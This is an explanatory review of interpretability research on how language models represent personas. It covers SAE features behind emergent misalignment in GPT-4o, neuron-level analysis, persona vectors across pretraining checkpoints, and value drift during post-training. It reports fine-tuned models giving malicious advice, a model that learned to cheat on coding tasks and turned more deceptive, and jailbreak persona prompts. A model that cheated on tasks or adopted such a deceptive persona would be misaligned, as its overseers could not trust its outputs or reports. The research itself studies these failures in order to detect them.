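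Goldenberg and Gross argue that a language model's processing has a fixed structure, so an emotion vector can change the output without reorganising anything. The structure is fixed, but a transformer's attention depends on its activations, so changing them can redirect it. Researchers could measure, for instance, whether the "desperate" vector narrows Claude's attention to threats. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a model had emotions if its emotion representations caused sustained changes of this kind.

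## Breaking personas down into features and neurons

A researcher has to choose a trait, such as sycophancy or altruism, before extracting a direction for it. This is a drawback when nobody knows what has changed inside a model, as when GPT-4o began praising Nazis after training on insecure code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features from ordinary text, and researchers can then check which features became more active after the training.

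### How an SAE splits up an activation

In a basic SAE, the encoder that computes the feature values *z* and the decoder that rebuilds the activation *h* as *ĥ* are:

*z = ReLU(hW_enc + b_enc)*

*ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, which *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* describes as an L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature values, weighted by *λ*. Without the penalty, training would not push most features to zero.

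Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. The SAE could rebuild the activation exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, or by setting the third to 5. The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the third feature alone. The penalty also makes feature values slightly too low. With *λ* at 0.1, the best value for the third feature is 4.95 instead of 5. Many newer SAEs reduce this problem with a function called JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged.

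To see what fine-tuning changed, researchers give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts and encode both sets of activations with the same SAE. They then calculate how much each feature's average value changed. The features that increased most are candidates for explaining the new behaviour. Some will reflect side effects, such as a change in the style of the answers, so researchers steer the model with each candidate to see whether it produces the behaviour.

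### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method to study why narrow training on bad answers makes a model broadly malicious. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, recorded as the model processed text from its pretraining data. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

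The researchers compared the models on 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most on average across nine misaligned models. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features were especially effective at producing misaligned answers.

The most effective feature had the tenth-largest increase, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". In pretraining documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activated on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Raising it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and lowering it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one that was most active on long passages of satirical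 bad advice.

The researchers chose these features for their ability to steer the model, so it's expected that they steer it well. The fact that the same features worked in models trained on different subjects is more informative. Even without steering, the increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

The feature may give an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

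No single feature reproduced the full pattern of behaviour in any fine-tuned model. Increasing the activity of the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas increasing the activity of a satire feature did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Those trained on subtly wrong advice had more activity in a feature for understatement.

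Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned a range of personas in pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified the bad ones because they made the bad answers more likely. Two other results support this explanation, which is close to the persona selection model. A version of GPT-4o with no training to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the misalignment can't simply come from losing safety training. Reinforcement learning also caused misalignment in the reasoning model o3-mini, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information about a character than a written answer. After this training, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning.

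The SAE is weaker evidence that the personas came from pretraining. It learned its dictionary from pretraining text, so it would tend to describe even a new representation as a combination of old ones. The researchers chose this text because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. They acknowledge that longer fine-tuning might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which can learn a shared dictionary for two models.

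Similar features exist in models other than GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation again became more active. Steering with single features made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it brought misaligned models almost back to their rates of misalignment before the fine-tuning.

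Vetter and colleagues also found that fine-tuning suppressed features related to safety and to the assistant's identity. Wang and colleagues ranked features only by how much they increased, so their search would have missed any that were suppressed. Becoming misaligned may therefore involve both strengthening a bad character and weakening the Assistant.

### The Assistant inside other roles

If fine-tuning can weaken the Assistant, a request to play someone else might switch it off altogether. *Many Are My Names* tested this in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model from Google. The model answered emotional messages as itself or as one of four characters: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote short stories with emotional characters. Together, these tasks produced 42,500 answers of 50 tokens each.

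They recorded SAE features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, on the words "you" and "I" and on the tokens between the user's message and the answer. They discarded features that were rarely active or equally active in all settings. For the tokens between turns, they also reworded the prompts and discarded features that depended on the exact wording. Finally, they steered with each remaining feature and had a language model describe how the answers changed. This left 108 features at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22, many of which affected tone, subject or literary style.

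Fifteen features made other speakers more like the Assistant:

| Effect of strengthening the feature | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant interrupts to comment on the role or story | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The character picks up the Assistant's habits, such as offering help | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| The character takes on aspects of an AI's identity | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The early features had broad effects, while those at layer 22 concerned narrower ideas, such as being Gemma. Three of the four features that brought out the Assistant persona could do so even after a character had started talking. But the four were not mainly active when the model was answering as the Assistant. One was most active at the start of stories, and strengthening it made the model explain how to write the story. A feature's effect under steering may therefore differ from what it normally responds to.

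On average, the features for the Assistant's habits were active in 82% of its own answers and 57% of the role-played characters' answers, but they were active in at most 2.2% of the stories. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of every character's answers. The researchers conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style and subject matter, while a character in a story lacks that core. They found the same contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, where the features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in 56% of role-play answers on average and almost never in stories.

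A simpler possible explanation for this result is that the validation feature represents a response to an upset person, which the Assistant and the four characters all have reason to give. In role-play, the user speaks directly to the character, often while upset, and almost any friendly character would offer comfort, whereas characters in a story have no user to comfort.

The feature for being Gemma is harder to explain this way. It was active in 11% to 68% of answers, depending on the character, and almost never in stories. An AI identity has no obvious place in three of the four characters, though the other was a robot. Some of the Assistant's identity seems to persist while the model plays these roles, as it did in the role-play tests of Llama 3.3 70B. All four characters were harmless and their answers were short, so the result may not extend to a cruel character or a long conversation.

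Role-play and stories shared a feature at layer 9 that was usually inactive when the model answered as the Assistant. It was active in 4% of the Assistant's answers, 45% of Jane's, nearly all of the other three characters' and every story. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant describing a character rather than like the character. When the researchers suppressed a similar feature in Llama, the elven archivist it was playing introduced herself as an expert in information management. They call the state that these features help produce Immersive Simulation Mode.

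The Assistant sometimes entered this state without a role-play prompt, most often when the user expressed stress (23% of answers) or anger (16%). In those cases it occasionally wrote stage directions. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered the state in its first answer and stayed there, while Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by its fourth answer. Llama's gradual change fits the idea of drifting away from the Assistant, but the test included only 12 emotional conversations, and the simulated user stayed emotional throughout.

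### What a dictionary can miss

These findings depend on the names that people or language models give to features. Wang and colleagues read the texts that activated each feature most strongly and used OpenAI's o3 to help describe them. One of their ten features was labeled "misc. fiction/narration", which hardly explains why strengthening it makes GPT-4o misaligned. "Toxic persona" is a more satisfying name, but it also summarizes only the texts that activated the feature most strongly.

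Labels based on steering are also less reliable because random directions can pass the same test as real features. In *Many Are My Names*, 72% of random directions at layer 9 changed the answers consistently enough to pass. Most of these effects had no clear theme and none produced the Assistant persona, so the main categories still hold, but labels for individual features are less certain.

The features also depend on the dictionary. In the example with three features, an SAE that lacked the third would represent (3, 4) with two active features instead of one. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes the number of features as a "knob" that sets how finely a researcher sees the model. A larger dictionary may split a single concept into two or three features, so counts like those in the table above partly reflect the choice of SAE.

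A short conversation can involve thousands or millions of feature values. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread also call many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features "boring" because they concern things like syntax. One remedy they tried was to average the residual stream over a whole turn before decomposing it. This seems well suited to personas, which should last longer than a single word.

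More fundamentally, researchers tend to find what they already know how to recognise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was easier because they were explaining a known behaviour that was easy to trigger and score. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the features for the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. But a person would have had to recognise that those features were important, and would much more easily overlook a disposition that no familiar character has.

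### Whether neurons are a better unit

Neurons avoid one of these problems, since they don't depend on a separately trained dictionary. In many current models, a neuron computes

*a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)*

and adds *a·w* to the residual stream. The vectors *g*, *u* and *w* are fixed after training. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first part works like a gate. The second part can be positive or negative, so the neuron can push along *w* or in the opposite direction. Researchers call these its two poles.

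The standard objection is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons and tolerating some interference. This could work because a space with *n* dimensions has only *n* perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Under superposition, each neuron would help represent many unrelated concepts, and researchers would need something like an SAE to separate them.

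Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish this view but now argues against it. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 on flaws in its architecture and on weak research tools. After some ordinary improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

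In this view, much of the remaining untidiness comes from neurons that start detecting related things during training. One neuron that detected the letter sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. The 90% figure therefore depends on how loosely one defines a neuron's job, and Cammarata says it also depends on how many weak activations one counts. The important disagreement is whether a network combines things for an understandable reason or merely because they don't interfere with one another.

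Newsroom America (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, lists several objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought it was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture.

Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers have since published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still consider some neurons polysemantic, meaning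 that they do several unrelated things.

A small share of active neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each 2.9% extra error. The share of neurons that Google's Gemma 3 models needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This suggests that someone could understand every neuron and still struggle to explain how they produce a character. The finding doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

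Anthropic's work on neurons examines what they contribute to the model's computation as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", but an automated description of what activates it did not mention the name. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has a single job, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

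Neurons and SAE features may both be useful, in different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 442,368 MLP neurons that all write to a residual stream of a few thousand numbers, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Persona vectors and the SAEs described above work on the residual stream, so they would still be needed even if the neurons have no superposition. Neurons without superposition could help explain which parts of the network produce a persona direction.

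Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library* records, for every neuron in Qwen3-8B, how the model answered "Who are you?" when only that neuron was pushed up, and again when it was pushed down. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. *Talkie Persona Library*, which Breen presents as a proof of concept, applies a similar method to a sample of neurons in a model trained only on text from before 1931.

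Both libraries are exploratory prototypes, and neither shows that a persona is stored in a single neuron. The pushes start at 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream, far outside normal operation. Most of the results come from one question, and language models assigned the labels. In the Qwen library, 536 of 580 clear cases gave the same result each time when rerun with different batches of prompts. Random directions often had consistent effects in Gemma, so a useful next test would be whether equally large random pushes produce as many strange identities.

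Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence about where a disposition comes from, because it avoids the circularity of describing a fine-tuned model with a dictionary learned from pretraining text. Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison for several deliberately altered models, including emergently misaligned ones, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so even without the circularity, the evidence points to pretraining as the source of much of the machinery.

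## Tracking persona directions through pretraining

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show that post-training reuses mechanisms the model already had, but finding out when those mechanisms formed requires checkpoints from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, most of them from early in pretraining. The first was saved after 4.2 billion tokens and the last after 6.1 trillion.

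### Describing a character called Alex

Persona vectors usually come from a model's answers under opposing system prompts, which a base model has not learned to follow. The researchers instead gave the model a description of a character to continue. For the trait of evil, one description presented Alex as a man who plans other people's suffering, and the opposing one as a natural helper. The model then completed a sentence about Alex, such as one in which he finds a neighbour's wallet.

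Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 unfinished sentences. The rest of the method followed the usual procedure for persona vectors, with GPT-4.1-mini filtering the continuations for both the trait and coherence.

To test a vector, they added it to the model's activations while the model completed 20 new sentences about Alex, ten times each, with no description of his character. The added vectors were large, at half the average size of the residual stream for the evil, sycophancy and impoliteness vectors and 30% for the humour vector. They measured the effect as the rise in the average trait score.

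### The first vectors that work

After 4.2 billion tokens, the model's continuations were still incoherent. After 8.4 billion, some were coherent but did not express the trait. Three of the four traits gave a usable vector at the next checkpoint, 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.22% of pretraining.

| Trait | First vector | Effect at that checkpoint | Effect in the finished base model |
|---|---|---|---|
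| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | +9.7 | +16.5 |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion tokens | +12.1 | +16.2 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion tokens | +16.9 | +38.1 |
| Humorous | 21 billion tokens | +1.2 (not significant) | +5.3 |

The texts from this period are crude but recognisable. After 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about Alex finding a security flaw by giving ordinary advice about protecting yourself. With the evil vector added, it wrote that Alex took over the system by creating an army and could go on to control the world's economy. With the humour vector added, it wrote that Alex traced the history of the internet to a well-known troll named Squid. The judge scored that text at 38.5.

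Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that each trait has its own onset, which depends on how common and how simple the trait is in pretraining text. The table supports only part of this, since three traits first appear at the same checkpoint and only humour appears later. The researchers also did not measure how common the traits are in the training data. The later ups and downs in effect size are hard to interpret with only 20 test sentences. For example, the effect for sycophancy was 42 points after 415 billion tokens and 14 after 3 trillion.

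The evidence for the early onset itself is stronger. The researchers used two controls. They steered the model equally strongly in random directions, and they built vectors from the same continuations after shuffling the labels that marked which ones showed the trait. Neither control had much effect at the five checkpoints tested, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger.

The method depends on coherent text, so the first three directions had formed by 12.6 billion tokens, possibly earlier. The later date for humour may likewise reflect when the model learned to write jokes rather than when it began to represent them.

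### Steering the finished assistant with early vectors

The researchers also added vectors from the base checkpoints to the activations of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the finished assistant. If an early vector still works there, some of what it represents must have survived the rest of pretraining as well as post-training. The table shows the effects in points out of 100, with statistically insignificant ones in brackets.

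| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | (+0.8) | no vector |
| 84 billion tokens | +3.4 | +4.1 | (+0.1) | (0.0) |
| 415 billion tokens | +2.1 | +7.2 | (+1.2) | (+0.2) |
| 3 trillion tokens | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| Finished base model | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |
| The assistant itself | +19.4 | +20.1 | +20.6 | +8.6 |

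Moskvoretskii and colleagues write in summary that pretraining "sets the persona" and post-training only adjusts its volume. This is reasonable for the end of pretraining. The finished base model's vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness had roughly a third to a half or more of the effect of the assistant's own vectors, although the comparison is loose for impoliteness because the layer and strength differed.

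The evidence is much weaker for the earliest vectors. The first evil vector raised the assistant's score by 0.09 points out of 100, which is statistically significant but far too small for a reader to notice. The impoliteness vector had no significant effect until 3 trillion tokens, about halfway through pretraining. Only the sycophancy vector had a clear effect from the start.

Preference training accounts for some of this weakness. The evil vector taken at 29 billion tokens raised the score by 11.9 points in the version of OLMo with only instruction tuning, but by 1.4 in the final assistant. However, the first evil vector had no significant effect on the instruction-tuned version either.

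### How far the directions move

A vector's cosine similarity to its counterpart in the finished base model rose steadily over training, from about 0.3 at the first usable checkpoint. Most of the change happened early, and vectors from neighbouring checkpoints stayed similar throughout.

A similarity of 0.3 sounds low, but it is far above chance. For two random vectors with *d* entries, cosine similarity averages zero, with a standard deviation of

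*1/√d*

OLMo 3 7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. But random vectors are too easy to beat as a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two unrelated persona vectors could easily be more similar than two random ones. The similarity between the earliest evil vector and the final humour vector would be a fairer baseline.

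Even so, a push along the early vector moves the activation only 30% as far in the final vector's direction as an equal push along the final vector itself, which may be why early vectors had so little effect on the assistant. Sycophancy fits this explanation, since its vector was the only one that stayed close to its starting point on the researchers' two-dimensional map, and its early vectors transferred best.

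Vectors can differ this much even when they come from the same checkpoint. For evil, the researchers tried replacing the descriptions of Alex with dialogues in which he is about to speak, and with short stories about unnamed people. In the finished base model, vectors from the three formats had similarities below 0.5 with one another. When only the judge model changed, from GPT-4.1-mini to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, vectors for the same trait had similarities of at least 0.93. Some of the gap between early and late vectors could therefore come from changes in what the model writes about Alex, as well as from changes in how it represents evil.

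Vectors from all three formats worked on one another's test prompts, with average effects of 12.8 points for descriptions, 12.2 for stories and 9.9 for dialogues. This order is not reliable, because dialogues had the largest effect when DeepSeek was the judge. Descriptions were the most practical, since 72% of their generated pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues.

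### Changes in what counts as evil

A trait label such as "evil" covers several kinds of behaviour, and their proportions can change. The psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, attacks by people whose pride is threatened, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort the evil continuations from each checkpoint into these categories. Sadism became more common early in pretraining, while threatened pride and idealism stayed rare.

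The sycophancy analysis used three categories: validating someone's emotions, accepting a false premise, and avoiding a direct challenge to a problematic view. Avoidance of direct challenges declined throughout pretraining, and emotional validation was rare at every checkpoint.

These trends come from the texts the researchers used to build the vectors, so they show what the model wrote about Alex more directly than what the vectors represent. The mix of traits also depends on the prompts. Even in the finished base model, steering with the vector built from descriptions produced more wounded pride, while the vector built from dialogues produced more idealism and very little sadism.

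### The replication on Apertus

Apertus-8B is a multilingual model whose training data and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, differ from OLMo's. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so it can't be used to check the very early onset seen in OLMo. The vectors for evil and impoliteness already worked at that checkpoint. The sycophancy vector's effect became significant at the third checkpoint, after 630 billion tokens. Humour was easier to steer than in OLMo.

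Transfer to the finished assistant again became strong much later. The effect of the impoliteness vector was below 10 points for every checkpoint up to 2.1 trillion tokens, then rose to 29 at 2.9 trillion. The effect of the sycophancy vector jumped similarly at 1.7 trillion but fell to almost nothing at the next checkpoint before recovering.

Evil was the main exception. No vector from Apertus's pretraining raised the assistant's evil score by more than about 9 points, and the one from the end of pretraining raised it by only 4.5. The researchers steered twice as strongly with the earliest vectors as with the latest, so these numbers cannot show whether transfer improved with training. Sadism again became more common during pretraining, but indirect sycophancy did not decline this time.

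### Moral words before moral judgments

Researchers can probe earlier checkpoints because probing doesn't require the model to write anything. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training. The simplest test was to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from neutral ones such as "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy passed 70% at the first checkpoint after training began, about 2 billion tokens in, and soon reached about 95%.

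This mostly shows that the model had learned to separate morally loaded words from neutral ones. A program that only looked at which words occurred, without using a language model, scored 86%. Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote pairs in which the moral judgement depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a younger brother or to humiliate him. To keep a probe from succeeding by memorising the words that differed, the test used a type of sentence that was absent from the probe's training data and shared almost none of those words.

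On this harder test, accuracy rose from 55% at the start to about 82% after roughly 19 billion tokens, with most of the improvement between 4 and 19 billion. The word-counting program scored about 60%. The first persona vectors in OLMo 3 also appear in this period, but the models differ in size and training data, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The order of events suggests that early evil vectors may transfer weakly because they mostly represent violent language, which is of little use for making a polite assistant give manipulative advice. In another sample from 21 billion tokens, for example, the steered model had Alex deal with business competitors by "killing and maiming". Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could check whether early vectors also respond to violent words in texts whose characters are kind.

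*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the same checkpoints to study six moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), each with its own probe direction. The average similarity between these directions was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 after about 10 billion tokens and then slowly fell to 0.29. The model seems to have learned early what the six concerns have in common and then gradually separated them somewhat. In the finished model, the directions for six non-moral properties, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of 0.01. What the moral directions share may still be emotional rather than moral, since the study did not compare them with emotionally charged text that had no moral content.

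### A conflicting result on emotions

The probe studies and the persona vectors both suggest that these directions form early in pretraining. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a later start for emotions in CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when it suddenly began to work. Anger and fear became steerable before sadness, surprise and disgust, for which the results were inconclusive. CrystalCoder could express anger on request well before steering worked, whereas some OLMo checkpoints gave effective vectors even though they seldom expressed the trait on request.

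Differences in method could explain much of this. She et al. used a push of fixed size, whereas Moskvoretskii et al. scaled theirs to the model's activations. She et al. also took their directions from the last token of a prompt about an emotional situation, rather than from text the model wrote in character. They briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogues, and their judge scored its answers against a steered answer from the finished chat model, a comparison that may have favoured later checkpoints.

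But the two studies also looked at different models and concepts, so the disagreement may be partly real. Running both methods on the same OLMo checkpoints would help settle it. For now, the 0.22% figure applies to three traits in one model, and other dispositions may become steerable much later.

An older study supports the transfer results, at least for the second half of pretraining. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, and found that early in training Amber could already distinguish true statements from false ones and toxic statements from harmless ones. They then steered the instruction-tuned chat model with a truthfulness vector taken from halfway through pretraining. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% when they used the chat model's own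 vector.

Comparisons of base and post-trained models are less precise about timing but cover more models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it tested had separable directions for five moral concerns, and that post-training selectively changed these directions. The threshold for "separable" was only slightly better than chance. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined behaviour and found that most base models already had political stances that correlated with those in their training data, and that the correlation persisted through post-training.

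### From working directions to a character

The transfer experiments don't show that the finished assistant uses the early direction. Steering with it might work only because it overlaps with a newer direction that the model does use, which a similarity of 0.3 would allow. One could test this by removing the overlap from the early vector and steering with the rest. If the rest had no effect, the early vector would work only through the overlap.

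A representation can also exist long before a model acts on it. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 32B and concludes that the model had a direction for valence before preference training, but that its choices came to depend on that direction much more strongly during preference training. A persona vector from early pretraining could similarly remain available through years of later development without affecting an assistant's default behavior.

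Moskvoretskii and colleagues also traced only four traits, so their results do not show when a whole character like the Assistant emerges. To find out, researchers could have each checkpoint write in many different roles and check when a direction separating helpful professionals from ghosts and tricksters first appears.

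## What instruction tuning and preference training change

Pretraining seems to supply much of the material for an assistant's character, but a base model can use it to write in the voice of almost any character. Researchers who follow models through post-training mostly find that instruction tuning changes the models' stated opinions more than preference training does, though some measurements of activations suggest that preference training affects harmful traits more.

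### Following opinions through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3. They asked each checkpoint saved during training 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions came from a collection written by people in 75 countries. The researchers removed purely factual questions, so the set includes "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" but would not include a question about the current immigration rate.

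Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers define a model's value on a topic as the average of each probability across its answers, for example 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

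They measured change in two ways. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the probabilities from the start of a training stage to the end. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability gets close to its highest or lowest point.

Instruction tuning used either WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers generated by an older OpenAI model. Neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions, but both changed the opinions the model expressed. After training on WildChat, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points, with a drift time of 0.09. After training on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 1 point, while the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15.

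These differences match the training data. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. But of the 500 neutral WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were refusals to take a position and only 38% were balanced answers. The models may therefore have learned GPT-3.5's habit of avoiding political questions more than any opinion on topics such as immigration.

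The researchers saved a WildChat checkpoint every 500 steps out of roughly 6,000, so a drift time of 0.09 means that most of the change had happened by about the first checkpoint. This short drift time needs careful interpretation because some of the early change probably comes from the model learning to answer questions as an assistant would, which a base model doesn't reliably do.

A much larger comparison supports the emphasis on instruction tuning. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only instruction tuning after pretraining. The released models had also gone through the later training stages, but the two versions of each model behaved very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on a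 programming task.

The team had not expected this and does not claim that it holds for other model families. They also did not report how the pretrained models scored without instruction tuning, so the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning cannot be separated in this result. One reader asked whether the instruction-tuning data included answers from a model that had been given a system prompt. The question matters because instruction tuning can copy dispositions that a different model acquired in another way. For example, the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 after it had gone through preference training.

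### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training their models on 60,908 pairs of answers from each of two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared three algorithms. PPO first trains a reward model to score answers, then trains the language model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its instruction-tuned version. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. SimPO does the same, but doesn't compare the language model with its instruction-tuned version.

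They conclude that preference training caused little or no drift, though their UltraFeedback results are less clear. On the three topics they tabulate, DPO never changed a probability by more than 13 points, but PPO raised support for action on climate change by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. Both increases are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration. A safer conclusion is that ordinary preference training usually changed opinions less than WildChat did.

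The mathematics of DPO helps to explain why. Let *y⁺* be the preferred answer to a prompt *x* and *y⁻* the rejected one. Let *π* be the model in training and *π₀* its instruction-tuned starting point. DPO makes this quantity as small as possible:

*−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )*

The function *σ* maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant, here 0.1. At the start, *π* and *π₀* are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both answers support immigration, but the preferred one is better written. If the model becomes more supportive and both answers become twice as likely, the two terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.69. If instead the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. DPO therefore trains the model on what distinguishes the answers, such as clarity, and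 not on the opinion they share.

Instruction tuning makes the example answer more likely without comparing it to a rejected one, so the model learns the answer's opinion along with its style.

The two preference datasets fit this explanation. Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs had what they call a low "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same position and differed mainly in things like length and tone.

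### Preference data with opposing opinions

To see what a larger gap would do, the researchers had a Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They then trained one set of models to prefer the supportive answers and another to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred position gained in the Llama model instruction-tuned on WildChat.

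| Preferred position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Against immigration | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| For abortion | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Against abortion | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| For the death penalty | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Against the death penalty | +14 | +81 | −1 |

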